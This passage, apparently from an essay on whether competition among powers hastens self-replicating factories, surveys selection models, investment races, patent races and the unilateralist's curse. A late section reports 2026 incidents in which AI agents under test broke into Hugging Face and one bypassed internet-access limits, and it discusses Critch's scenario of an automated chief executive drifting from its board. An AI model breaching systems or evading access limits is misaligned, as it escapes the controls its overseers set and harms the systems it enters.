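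An investor who saves more may outlast one who chooses better investments but spends freely. Among factories, selection over many rounds therefore works against producers that risk everything on the fastest expansion, at least when failure destroys most of what they own. A reckless producer may still win a short race, since its good luck can last that long.

### Selection at a frontier

Selection is harshest when producers spread into unowned territory. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a civilisation spreading between the stars for a very long time. Settlers send out small ships, which he calls seeds. Each seed that reaches a suitable star founds a colony, which later sends out seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that settlers have different values or can change them, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

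Let $x$ be the distance from one colony to the next, $T$ the time between founding them, and $G$ the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. Settlers at the very front of the wave must then behave in the way that solves

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1.$$

Settlers at the front travel as fast as they can while just managing to replace themselves. If each colony there founded two more, some settlers could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or aim for more distant stars and lose more seeds on the way. They would found fewer colonies but still enough to survive, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until $G$, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, falls to 1. A colony at the front may then launch a huge number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony.

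Settlers at the front can't spare resources for comfort, safety or art, since anyone who did would fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because the settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and abandon the rest. In two cases he analyses, the fastest strategy is to stay at home while the economy is growing quickly and launch only when growth slows, so competition for new territory doesn't always favour whoever leaves first.

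The result depends heavily on the absence of property rights. In March 1998, Hanson told the cryptographer Wei Dai on a mailing list that settlers without property rights already move at the fastest possible speed, so enforcing such rights could only slow them down. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the resources needed to catch settlers who have slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last but said somebody would have to model it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

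Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops and so have many generations to evolve. Its own model has ships crossing much longer distances, which leaves few generations and less opportunity for selection.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a different objection in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. He argued that the first could expand almost exactly as fast as the second and start creating happy lives once it had reached the most distant galaxies it could. The instructions for this would take up perhaps a billionth of a probe's memory and might slow its journey by a trillionth. Because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, the race would end before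 such a small difference could matter, as it would over an unlimited distance. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions from changing on the way. Hanson agreed that this could work if the settlers had enough foresight and self-control to put off enjoying what they owned.

The same reasoning applies on Earth, where the race would be much shorter. Suppose two systems each start with a one-hectare factory and grow until they cover all the land, which takes about 33 doublings. If one grows 1 percent more slowly than the other, it ends up with 44 percent of the land. If it grows 5 percent more slowly, it gets 24 percent, and at 20 percent, less than 1 percent. Producers could therefore keep aims that slow their growth only slightly without losing much land, but would probably give up or postpone aims that slow it a lot.

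Shulman's argument also weakens the contrast between one power and many. Even without rivals, a single power with large long-term aims would have a reason to expand quickly now and enjoy the results later. It would be under less pressure, though, because a ten-year pause would lose it ten years of growth but no land.

Most land on Earth has an owner, and a government can reach a mine or factory on its territory within hours, so Hanson's frontier model fits poorly there. It fits better in places with weak or disputed ownership, such as the deep seabed or the asteroids, and would fit the whole planet only if governments lost control of their territory. Even the three DAOs in Critch's story have something like property rights once they divide the planet, and their fear of war would keep them expanding even if selection had no time to work.

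### Whether productive firms grow faster

Existing firms provide a test of whether market competition helps faster producers grow. If selection is strong, the more productive firms in an industry should gain market share from the others.

In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues looked for selection among manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first separated the two terms of Price's equation by measuring how much of each industry's rise in productivity came from firms improving and how much from more productive firms gaining share. Suppose two firms employ the same number of workers, and one produces 10 units per worker and the other 20, for an average of 15. If the better firm grows until it employs two-thirds of the workers, the average rises to 16.7 even though neither firm has improved.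 If both firms instead learn to produce 10% more per worker and their shares stay the same, the average rises to 16.5. The study found that learning within firms mattered more than selection between them, and that larger firms did most of the learning.

In the second part of the study, Dosi and colleagues measured how closely a firm's growth follows its productivity and found only a weak relationship in all four countries. Firms that had recently become more productive than their rivals gained more than firms that had been ahead all along. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones.

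Secchi (2010) reports in *Corporate performances and market selection* that more efficient Italian and French industrial firms earned persistently higher profits, but neither productivity nor profit had much to do with which firms grew. The efficient firms apparently had the means to expand and often didn't use them. Holm and colleagues suggest some reasons. Owners differ in how much they want to expand, so the producer with the lowest costs may be content to stay small. A growing firm may also have to offer higher wages to attract workers, which raises its costs and reduces its advantage.

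These findings count against a simple reading of Critch's claim, in which producing quickly is enough to win. They are less informative about firms run entirely by machines. A robot factory wouldn't have to raise wages to expand, and if it made its own robots and machine tools, higher productivity would let it grow faster without first finding customers. That would remove some of the obstacles that hold back efficient firms today, but owners could still take the profits and stop growing. Selection among automated firms might therefore act less on productivity than on how strongly their owners, or the AI systems that run them, pursue growth.

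## Acting early for fear of being overtaken

Selection works by changing who owns the factories, which can take many doublings. Fear of a rival can work much sooner. A government that planned to build its first self-replicating factory in ten years may start now because it expects another government to start in five. Because this can happen before anyone has fallen behind, fear could bring forward the first such factory, which selection could do little to speed up.

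In Critch's example, company boards tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in with them because each board thinks its rivals are doing the same. They give up this oversight before any careful company has gone bankrupt. Critch blames a failure of bargaining between the boards and mentions antitrust law as an obstacle.

Christiano replied that the chief executive in this story is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what its owners want. If only regular meetings stop it from drifting away from the board's real wishes while keeping the board happy from day to day, he considered it a central example of what alignment research is meant to avoid. A trustworthy chief executive could work quickly on its own and still hand over the proceeds when asked. Critch thought that even a faithful system would make trade-offs the board regretted, because the board had told it to hurry.

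The company speeds up in both accounts, so the date of the first factory depends more on whether anyone can stop the race than on which account is right. Shulman argued in the same discussion that a handful of governments have power over these companies and could slow down and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to do so if honest AI advisers warned them that they would otherwise die.

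Skipping the meetings makes a company faster whatever its rivals do, so the boards would need an agreement with penalties to stop the race. A race would be easier to stop between two countries that each prefer to wait as long as the other waits, because inspections might be enough to reassure them.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable when an investment can't be undone and its return is uncertain. Suppose a robot factory costs $100 million, has no resale value, and will prove within a year to be worth either $160 million or $60 million, with equal chances. Building it now brings an expected gain of $10 million. A company that waits a year builds only if the news is good, so it has an even chance of gaining $60 million, an expected gain of $30 million. Paulsen (2012), in *Essays in Equilibrium Finance*, compares having the choice to wait to holding a stock option. A company that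 builds now pays for the factory and also gives up the right to decide later.

A rival can take away the chance to build later. If a rival has a probability $q$ of building first and leaving no room for a second factory, waiting is worth only $30(1-q)$ million dollars, and building now is better once $q$ exceeds two-thirds. Fast growth makes waiting less attractive even without rivals. If the company discounts future gains at 0.59 a year, the growth rate Binder estimated for a fully automated economy, waiting is worth about $17 million. A 40 percent chance of being beaten is then enough for the company to build now.

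Competition can also change how much capacity an industry builds. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled firms that sell the same product and can add capacity at any time, and found that competition greatly reduces the value of waiting. Firms in such a model build more whenever the price of their product reaches a threshold. Let one unit of capacity cost $1 and produce one unit of output a year. Let $r$ be the discount rate, $\mu$ the trend growth rate of demand and $\sigma$ its volatility. Under perfect competition, where each firm is too small to affect the price, the threshold is

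$$p^* = (r-\mu)\frac{\beta}{\beta-1},$$

where $\beta$ is the positive solution of $r = \beta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)$. If demand never changed, the price would only have to cover the interest on the capital, $r$. Uncertainty raises the threshold because firms need some good years to make up for the bad ones.

With $n$ equal firms the threshold becomes

$$p_n = \frac{p^*}{1-\dfrac{1}{n\varepsilon}}.$$

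Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. New capacity lowers the price of everything a firm already sells. A firm with no rivals bears all of that loss, while a firm with a tenth of the market bears a tenth of it and its rivals bear the rest.

The table uses a discount rate of 4 percent, no trend in demand, volatility of 20 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.5. These values make $\beta$ equal to 2 and $p^*$ equal to 0.08.

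| Number of firms | Yearly revenue per $100 of capacity that prompts building | Capacity at the same demand, compared with perfect competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 | 19% |
| 2 | $12.00 | 54% |
| 10 | $8.57 | 90% |
| Very many | $8.00 | 100% |

If demand instead rose steadily by 2 percent a year, a lone firm would add any given piece of capacity 55 years later than a perfectly competitive industry would. With two firms the delay would be 20 years, and with ten it would be about three and a half, so most of the gain in speed comes from adding the second firm.

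These figures do not account for the fear of being overtaken. In Grenadier's equilibrium, each firm commits to an investment plan that depends on demand and keeps to it even if a rival builds more than expected. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that firms would not behave this way. If others are waiting for a price of $12, a firm can build at $11 and take the growth they were waiting for. When firms can respond to each other, they found an equilibrium in which two firms are enough to remove all the value of waiting. Both are ready to build at $8, because neither can gain by waiting for a higher price while the other builds.

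In *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, Steg (2024) shows that two firms can keep some of the value of waiting if each one's plans depend on how much the other owns. A firm that builds too much then leads its rival to build at lower prices later, which makes building ahead of the rival unprofitable. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, finds one equilibrium that restores Grenadier's threshold and another in which two firms wait as long as a monopolist would, because each responds instantly if the other builds sooner.

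The same two firms could therefore start building at $8, $12 or $24, depending on how each expects the other to react. Waiting for $24 requires each firm to see immediately what the other is doing, which would be difficult for governments that hide their factories from each other.

### Racing to be first

Firms that add capacity gradually always leave something for others to build. Building the first self-replicating factory would be one large step, more like the decision that the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed in 1985. In their model, two firms can adopt a new technology that keeps getting cheaper. Both would like to wait for a lower price, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows.

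Suppose the cost of building a factory falls by 10 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. The factory earns $15 million a year while it is the only one, and $6 million a year once a rival has built another. Waiting a year saves about 15 percent of the cost, counting interest. A firm with no rivals therefore builds when the cost reaches $100 million, because 15 percent of that equals the $15 million a year it gives up by waiting. A second firm, which can earn only $6 million a year, waits until the cost reaches $40 million, about nine years later.

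If two firms are racing, neither can safely wait for the cost to fall to $100 million. A rival could build a month before that and enjoy nine years without competition, so the first firm would plan to build two months before, and so on. The process stops when going first is worth no more than going second. Let $t$ be the date of the first factory and $s$ the date of the second, both measured in years from when a lone firm would build. In millions of dollars,

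$$\frac{15}{0.05}\left(e^{-0.05t}-e^{-0.05s}\right)=100\left(e^{-0.15t}-e^{-0.15s}\right).$$

The left side is the extra profit from going first, and the right side is the extra cost. Since $s$ is about 9.2, the solution is $t = -5.7$. The first factory appears nearly six years earlier than it would with a lone firm and costs $176 million. The race also cuts total profit about in half, from $200 million in present value for a lone firm to $101 million for the two firms together.

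The race starts even earlier if the loser gets nothing. If the first firm could keep its rival out forever, it would build 11 years before a lone firm, at a cost of $300 million, and make no profit. States might believe the loser gets nothing if they expected the first self-replicating factory to decide who rules the world. Companies have less reason to believe this. Novy-Marx finds that a firm generally can't shut out a rival just by building a lot, because growing demand and worn-out equipment keep making room for new investment. A state, however, might shut out its rivals by force.

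Adding competitors doesn't always make the first firm invest earlier. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010), a survey of investment models, describes one in which the first of three firms invests later than the first of two, though still earlier than a lone firm. The second firm hurries to get ahead of the third, so the first has less time alone in the market and less to gain from leading.

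Secrecy can also weaken the race. In another model in the survey, a firm doesn't know its rival's costs, and whoever invests first keeps the market. Each time conditions improve and the rival still doesn't invest, the firm learns that the rival's costs are probably high. It invests earlier than it would if it ignored the rival, but not so early that it gives up all its profit. A power that doesn't know its rival's costs can therefore be more patient, although mutual restraint is harder when construction is hidden.

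Firms that already earn good profits may hold back together, because a race would damage their existing business. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report that firms with substantial capacity can sustain this restraint, especially in volatile or fast-growing markets. Firms that own nothing yet can't, since they have no profits to protect. By analogy, two rich, established countries might put off building self-replicating factories while a poorer challenger would not.

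### More laboratories, earlier inventions

Before anybody can build a self-replicating factory, somebody has to invent one. Economists study competition to invent with models of patent races, in which the first to succeed gets the whole prize. Suppose each laboratory has a constant chance $h$ of succeeding per year, independently of the others. With $n$ laboratories, the chance that all of them are still trying after $t$ years is $e^{-nht}$, and the expected wait is

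$$\frac{1}{nh}.$$

If $h$ is 0.05, one laboratory takes 20 years on average to succeed and has a 22 percent chance of succeeding within five. With ten laboratories, the first success takes two years on average and has a 92 percent chance of coming within five. The extra laboratories would help much less if they all tried the same idea or were waiting for the same chip.

A single power could run ten laboratories too. Competition speeds up invention only if it leads to more attempts or more effort, and a race for a prize tends to do both. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, a laboratory costs $10 billion to set up, and the discount rate is 0.05. In a race among $n$ laboratories, each one's chance of winning is worth

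$$\frac{hV}{r+nh}=\frac{0.05\times100}{0.05+0.05n}=\frac{100}{n+1}$$

billion dollars. New laboratories keep joining until this falls to $10 billion, which happens when there are nine. The expected wait is then 2.2 years.

A single owner of all the laboratories, seeking the same $100 billion, would set up two and wait ten years on average for success. The first laboratory adds $50 billion of expected value, the second about $17 billion and the third only $8 billion, which is less than it costs. Competitors keep joining beyond two because much of each newcomer's expected winnings comes from reducing the other laboratories' chances. This makes the race much faster but wasteful for the laboratories as a group.

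Real firms also decide how much to spend. In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled firms that commit all their money at the start. As more firms enter, each one spends less, but their total effort rises. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde modelled firms that pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. Each of these firms spends more when it has more rivals. In both models, more competitors mean an earlier expected date for the invention.

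Uncertainty about the value of the prize gives laboratories, like factories, a reason to wait. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe the economist Helen Weeds's model of a patent race between two laboratories, in which the patent's value rises and falls unpredictably. A planner running both laboratories would start the first later than the earlier of two rivals would, and the second later still. If the planner merged them into one institute with twice the cost and twice the chance of success, it would start later than even the second rival. By waiting, the planner can avoid paying for research that may turn out to be worth little, but a rival that waits risks losing the patent.

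### Protecting an existing business

The competitors in these races are equals, but one of them may already dominate the market. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider, because a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. This is called the replacement effect. Suppose a robot maker earns $10 million a year, and a better robot would raise this to $15 million. If nobody else can invent the better robot, it is worth $5 million a year to the company. A newcomer could earn $8 million a year from it, so the newcomer would pay more to invent it.

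If the newcomer threatens to enter and cut the monopolist's profit to $3 million, the monopolist must compare $15 million with $3 million. Getting the invention first is then worth $12 million a year to the monopolist, more than the $8 million it is worth to the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the monopolist will outbid the newcomer because one seller can earn more than two competing sellers earn together.

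Gilbert and Newbery's argument works best when the invention goes to whoever spends the most. If research might succeed at any time, the monopolist also has a reason to go slowly, since it keeps earning its $10 million a year until somebody succeeds. It may also patent an invention to block others and never use it. A threatened monopolist could therefore invent a self-replicating factory earlier without building one any earlier.

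### What changes for a singleton

A singleton has no newcomer to keep out, so it lacks the motive Gilbert and Newbery describe. If it cared only about the robot maker's profits, the better robot would be worth $5 million a year to it. But a singleton that values its people's welfare also counts what customers gain from better and cheaper robots. If the total benefit from robots rises from $20 million to $30 million a year, the invention is worth $10 million a year to the singleton, which is more than it is worth to the newcomer but less than to the threatened monopolist. Arrow concluded that even a competitive industry has less incentive to invent than would be best for society, because inventors capture only part of the benefit.

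The same change could close the gap between the singleton and the nine competing laboratories. The singleton set up only two laboratories because it valued the invention at the $100 billion a patent holder would earn. If the invention were worth $1 trillion to everyone together, a singleton that counted all of that value would also set up nine. The benefits of self-replicating production could plausibly be ten times any inventor's profits, but a singleton would have to recognise them in advance and be willing to pay.

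A singleton that produces for its own people captures the whole benefit, so it would also have no reason to hold back to keep prices high, as the lone firm in the Grenadier example did when it waited for a price of $24. Paulsen explains that a welfare-maximising planner also delays when demand becomes more uncertain, by the same amount as a perfectly competitive industry. In the table, the planner would build at $8, as the competitive industry does. The 55-year gap is therefore evidence about profit-seeking monopolies, but provides little evidence about a singleton that wants abundance.

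A singleton could build the first factory sooner than competing firms would. If the factory's full benefit were $30 million a year, twice what a lone seller could earn from it, the singleton would build when the cost fell to $200 million. That is about seven years before the lone seller would build, and a year before the two racing firms would. Firms would build sooner than the singleton only in the race where the loser gets nothing.

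However, a singleton would also count the harms, much of which rivals often leave others to bear. If the factory caused $20 million a year of pollution and danger, the net benefit would fall to $10 million, and the singleton would wait until the cost fell to about $67 million. It would then build about four years after the lone seller and nearly ten years after racing firms that ignored the harm. Competition therefore most clearly speeds up the first factory when the factory is profitable or strategically valuable for its builder but dangerous for everyone else.

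If a singleton allowed private firms to compete, many of the races between them would continue unless it used its authority to stop them. But a leading state that still has a serious challenger has a great deal to lose, like the threatened monopolist, so its motive to hurry could be strongest just before it becomes secure.

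## How many independent deciders there are

Fear of a rival can hurry a government into building. But even if governments ignored each other, a self-replicating factory would be more likely to appear when many of them could build one, because only one would have to decide to do it.

If each of $n$ deciders builds with probability $p$, independently of the others, they all refuse with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one builds is therefore

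$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is 10 percent, the chance that at least one decider builds is 10 percent with one decider, 19 percent with two and 65 percent with ten. For the chance with ten deciders to be only 10 percent, $p$ would have to be about 1 percent.

### Mistakes by well-meaning deciders

Governments don't have to be selfish for this to happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Each nation judges the plan by its effect on the common good. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost 1°C. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, a problem the paper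 calls the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, a project has a true value $V$, and each agent's estimate of it is $V + d$, where $d$ is a random error. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose $V$ is −1, so the project would do harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has a 16 percent chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less.

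Agents who know about the curse can allow for it, even if they can't talk to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious they should be when projects are as likely to be good as bad. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. If two agents could act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. When all four follow this rule, the chance that somebody starts the harmful project falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. A good project with a value of +1 would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

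This solution depends on the agents wanting the same thing, and rivals don't. A country that correctly estimates the total harm may still go ahead if others would bear much of it. Competition can then raise $p$ as well as $n$, and fear of being overtaken can raise $p$ further.

The number of deciders matters much less for a project that nearly everyone likes. In the same model, a lone agent would start such a project 84 percent of the time, and at least one of four agents almost always would. If self-replicating factories look plainly beneficial, even a single power will probably build one. This mechanism therefore supports Critch's comparison most when a typical government would refuse to build one.

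*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the conclusion that people should hold back when others disagree with them, because Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support it. If the objection is right, the world may benefit from having many deciders, but they would still build more factories.

### What the formula leaves out

Governments don't decide independently, because they read the same research and may come to take advice from the same AI systems. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that early tests make self-replicating factories look dangerous. Each government then has a 2 percent chance of building one, compared with 42 percent if the tests are reassuring. Every government still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten builds is 35 percent, rather than the 65 percent it would be if they decided independently.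 If all ten always reached the same decision, it would be 10 percent, the same as for one government.

Some deciders can also stop others. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is reversed when any member of a group can block a project, as when one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution, because the most pessimistic member then decides the outcome. If a factory needed the consent of ten governments, and each was independently 90 percent likely to agree, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of going ahead.

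A supplier can block a self-replicating factory without any legal authority. The factory needs chips from outside until it can make its own, and Shulman noted in the discussion under Critch's 2021 post that only a couple of companies led the chip industry. Suppose ten governments each independently have a 10 percent chance of wanting a factory, and the only chip supplier has a 50 percent chance of refusing them all. The supplier's possible refusal lowers the chance of at least one factory from 65 percent to 33 percent.

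The formula also treats each decision as final, but a government that decides against building can change its mind. A single government with a 10 percent chance of building each year has a 65 percent chance of having built within ten years, the same as the chance that at least one of ten governments builds if each decides only once. If ten governments also reconsidered every year, the chance of a factory within two years would be 88 percent. If governments keep reconsidering, a factory is eventually built with either one government or ten, and the number of governments affects only when.

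The number of deciders affects whether anyone ever builds only if the chance that a government decides to build fades over time. A ban might become more secure as people got used to it, for example. The last column of the table assumes that each government's chance is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year after that.

| Governments | Each decides once | Each reconsiders every year for ten years | Each reconsiders forever, but its chance halves every year |
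|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 88% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 87% |

A single power therefore has a lasting advantage in restraint only if its refusal is stable and it controls its own territory. A world government would in practice have many deciders if its provinces, ministries or companies could each start a factory in secret.

A lone ruler may be less reluctant to build a self-replicating production system than the average government in a group of ten. If each of the ten has an independent 10 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent, and a lone ruler could be just as likely to build one.

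### Whether someone would say yes

Binder expects regulation to slow automation, but he thinks stopping it would be very hard because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state bans the robots, the builders move to a neighboring state, and the states that allow the robots collect the gains. If the United States refrains and China doesn't, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both refrained, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. A country that allowed them would be much richer within a few years, so the temptation would never fade, and Binder concludes that someone would allow them.

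Automation would also increase the number of countries whose decisions matter. Today, a small population limits how much a country can produce. Binder writes that once industry no longer needs workers, many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, and that a small state with automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous one without it.

Generous governments would be tempted as well as ambitious ones. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even that might not satisfy demand. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, when one reader asked who would buy a car every other day, another replied that there is no limit to what could be spent on an arms race or on a project to remake the world to fit a religion or an ideology.

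Shulman's argument that a handful of governments could slow down and still stay ahead is also a reply to Binder. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Their lead in AI and computing was even greater. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than the risk of human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman also thought there were few enough of them to reach an agreement.

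Whether they could stop a country that said yes depends on its size and how fast it grows. By Binder's figure, a country that automates and reinvests half of what it produces would double its output every 20 months. If it started with 1 percent of world output and automated alone, while the rest of the world grew at 2 percent a year, it would need almost 12 years to match the rest of the world combined. After four years it would still produce only about 5 percent as much as the rest of the world. The great powers would have years to cut off its chips or bomb its power stations. A country that started with a fifth of world output would catch up in three and a half years, and if it had nuclear weapons, nobody could safely bomb it at any point.

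Binder's "someone" therefore has to be a country that the others can't coerce. Only a few countries qualify, though much faster machines could add more. If a country with 1 percent of world output doubled its output every month, it would match the rest of the world's current output in under seven months. Shulman accepted that his argument might fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them.

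The great powers would also need a reason to intervene, which in Shulman's argument is a warning from honest AI advisers. If a government's advisers told it that a factory would be safe and very profitable, it would have little reason to ban the factory and a good reason to build its own. Shulman's argument is therefore a reason to think factories are less likely to spread out of control, but a much weaker reason to think nobody would build the first one.

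Critch doubted that the warning would come in time. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that favours efficiency over those values builds fully automated companies and slowly gains influence. The change is too gradual to make the two cultures' leaders meet and regulate the group. By the time the group has made its culture powerful enough to threaten the other, that culture's leaders can no longer suppress it, and the rival culture lets a similar group develop. Critch thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would give up control in this way until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

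Any bargain between them would also have to last. If each party had a 1 percent chance of breaking it each year, an agreement between two powers would have a 45 percent chance of failing within 30 years, and one between ten powers would have a 95 percent chance. This supports Shulman's emphasis on small numbers of powers, but also means that even two fairly trustworthy powers would need inspections and penalties.

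### Past cases of restraint

The history of nuclear weapons provides some evidence for both Binder's and Shulman's views. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he abandoned the vow because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

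The great powers had more success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, pressure and promises of protection persuaded many capable countries to go without them, although none of this prevented the first bomb from being built.

Secrecy has been harder to maintain. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and each kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The governments had overlooked that anyone who could work out the design could also decide whether to reveal it.

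Rabbits may be a closer precedent for a self-replicating factory, because they make their own copies. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but hardly anyone had. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar concern about gene drives, which pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half. A single release might be enough to spread the gene widely. Self-replicating factories would be easier to contain than rabbits, however, because satellites can see them and grass can't supply what they need to copy themselves.

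Governments can also break agreements in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. It could hide laboratories, but it would have had more trouble hiding an industrial base that doubled every year or two. Biological weapons also don't make a country rich, so the economic temptation to build them was much weaker than it would be for self-replicating production systems. Successful bans on weapons are therefore limited evidence about whether governments would give up such systems.

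### The AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies are a more recent example of commercial rivals showing restraint, although none of them was deciding whether to build a self-replicating factory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 3 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

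OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was halting other training and tool use for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI accepted these delays although its rivals were not doing the same. Within ten days of the incident, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon.

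These pauses suggest that companies can show restraint despite competition. But each followed an incident at the company that paused, so the company had its own reasons to stop. Restraint for the sake of everyone else is harder to find. In February, Anthropic had weakened a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

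In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Evaluators can find dangers, but their presence doesn't slow anyone down. Coordinating the pace requires the consent of companies that may not want to slow down, and three days after the essay appeared, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

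On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Three days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." So the government with the most authority over these companies was not imposing a slowdown. Shulman expected one only if leaders believed that the alternative was their own destruction, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that serious incidents and public warnings from the companies may not be enough to convince a government of that danger.

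On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force." The United States had also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, with further talks due by November. The channel could help the two countries reach the kind of bargain Shulman described, but it doesn't commit either of them to holding back.

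## What a single power could do

Critch grants that a singleton could cover the Earth with factories. To do so as quickly as competing powers would, it would need to gain more from controlling every laboratory, mine and factory than it lost by having nobody to expose its mistakes. It would also have to want the factories, which being able to build them doesn't guarantee.

### Reinvestment and research

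Selection takes years to shift production towards the countries that reinvest most. A single power could order full reinvestment on the first day, but the order would achieve little at first because the industries that make machinery would still be too small. If it saw automation coming, it could expand those industries beforehand. But it would have to persuade or force billions of people to consume less, and it couldn't point to a foreign enemy as the reason.

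Unified control could save more time in research, because rivals who keep secrets repeat each other's failures. Suppose engineers have 100 possible designs for an essential part of a self-replicating factory, only one of them works, and a laboratory needs a year to test each. A director with ten laboratories gives each one a different list of ten designs, and they find the answer in 5.5 years on average. Ten secretive laboratories would each work through all 100 designs in a random order. With $n$ such laboratories, the expected wait in years is about

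$$\frac{100}{n+1}+\frac{1}{2},$$

which is 9.6 years for ten. Matching the director would take 19 of them.

In this example, secrecy never quite doubles the wait, so a race can make up for it by attracting more laboratories. In the earlier example, when the prize for an invention was $100 billion, racing firms set up nine laboratories and a single owner set up two. Nine secretive laboratories would find the right design in 10.5 years on average, while two coordinated ones would take 25.5. A singleton that valued the invention enough to set up nine would take about six years.

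Firms also do too little research when others can copy the results. Economists call the benefits that reach other firms spillovers. They are hard to measure because a company's research gives ideas to firms that use similar technology but takes customers from firms that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects among US firms by using patents to measure how similar their technology was and sales to measure how much their markets overlapped. If $T_i$ lists the share of firm $i$'s patents in each technical field, one of their measures of how close two firms are is

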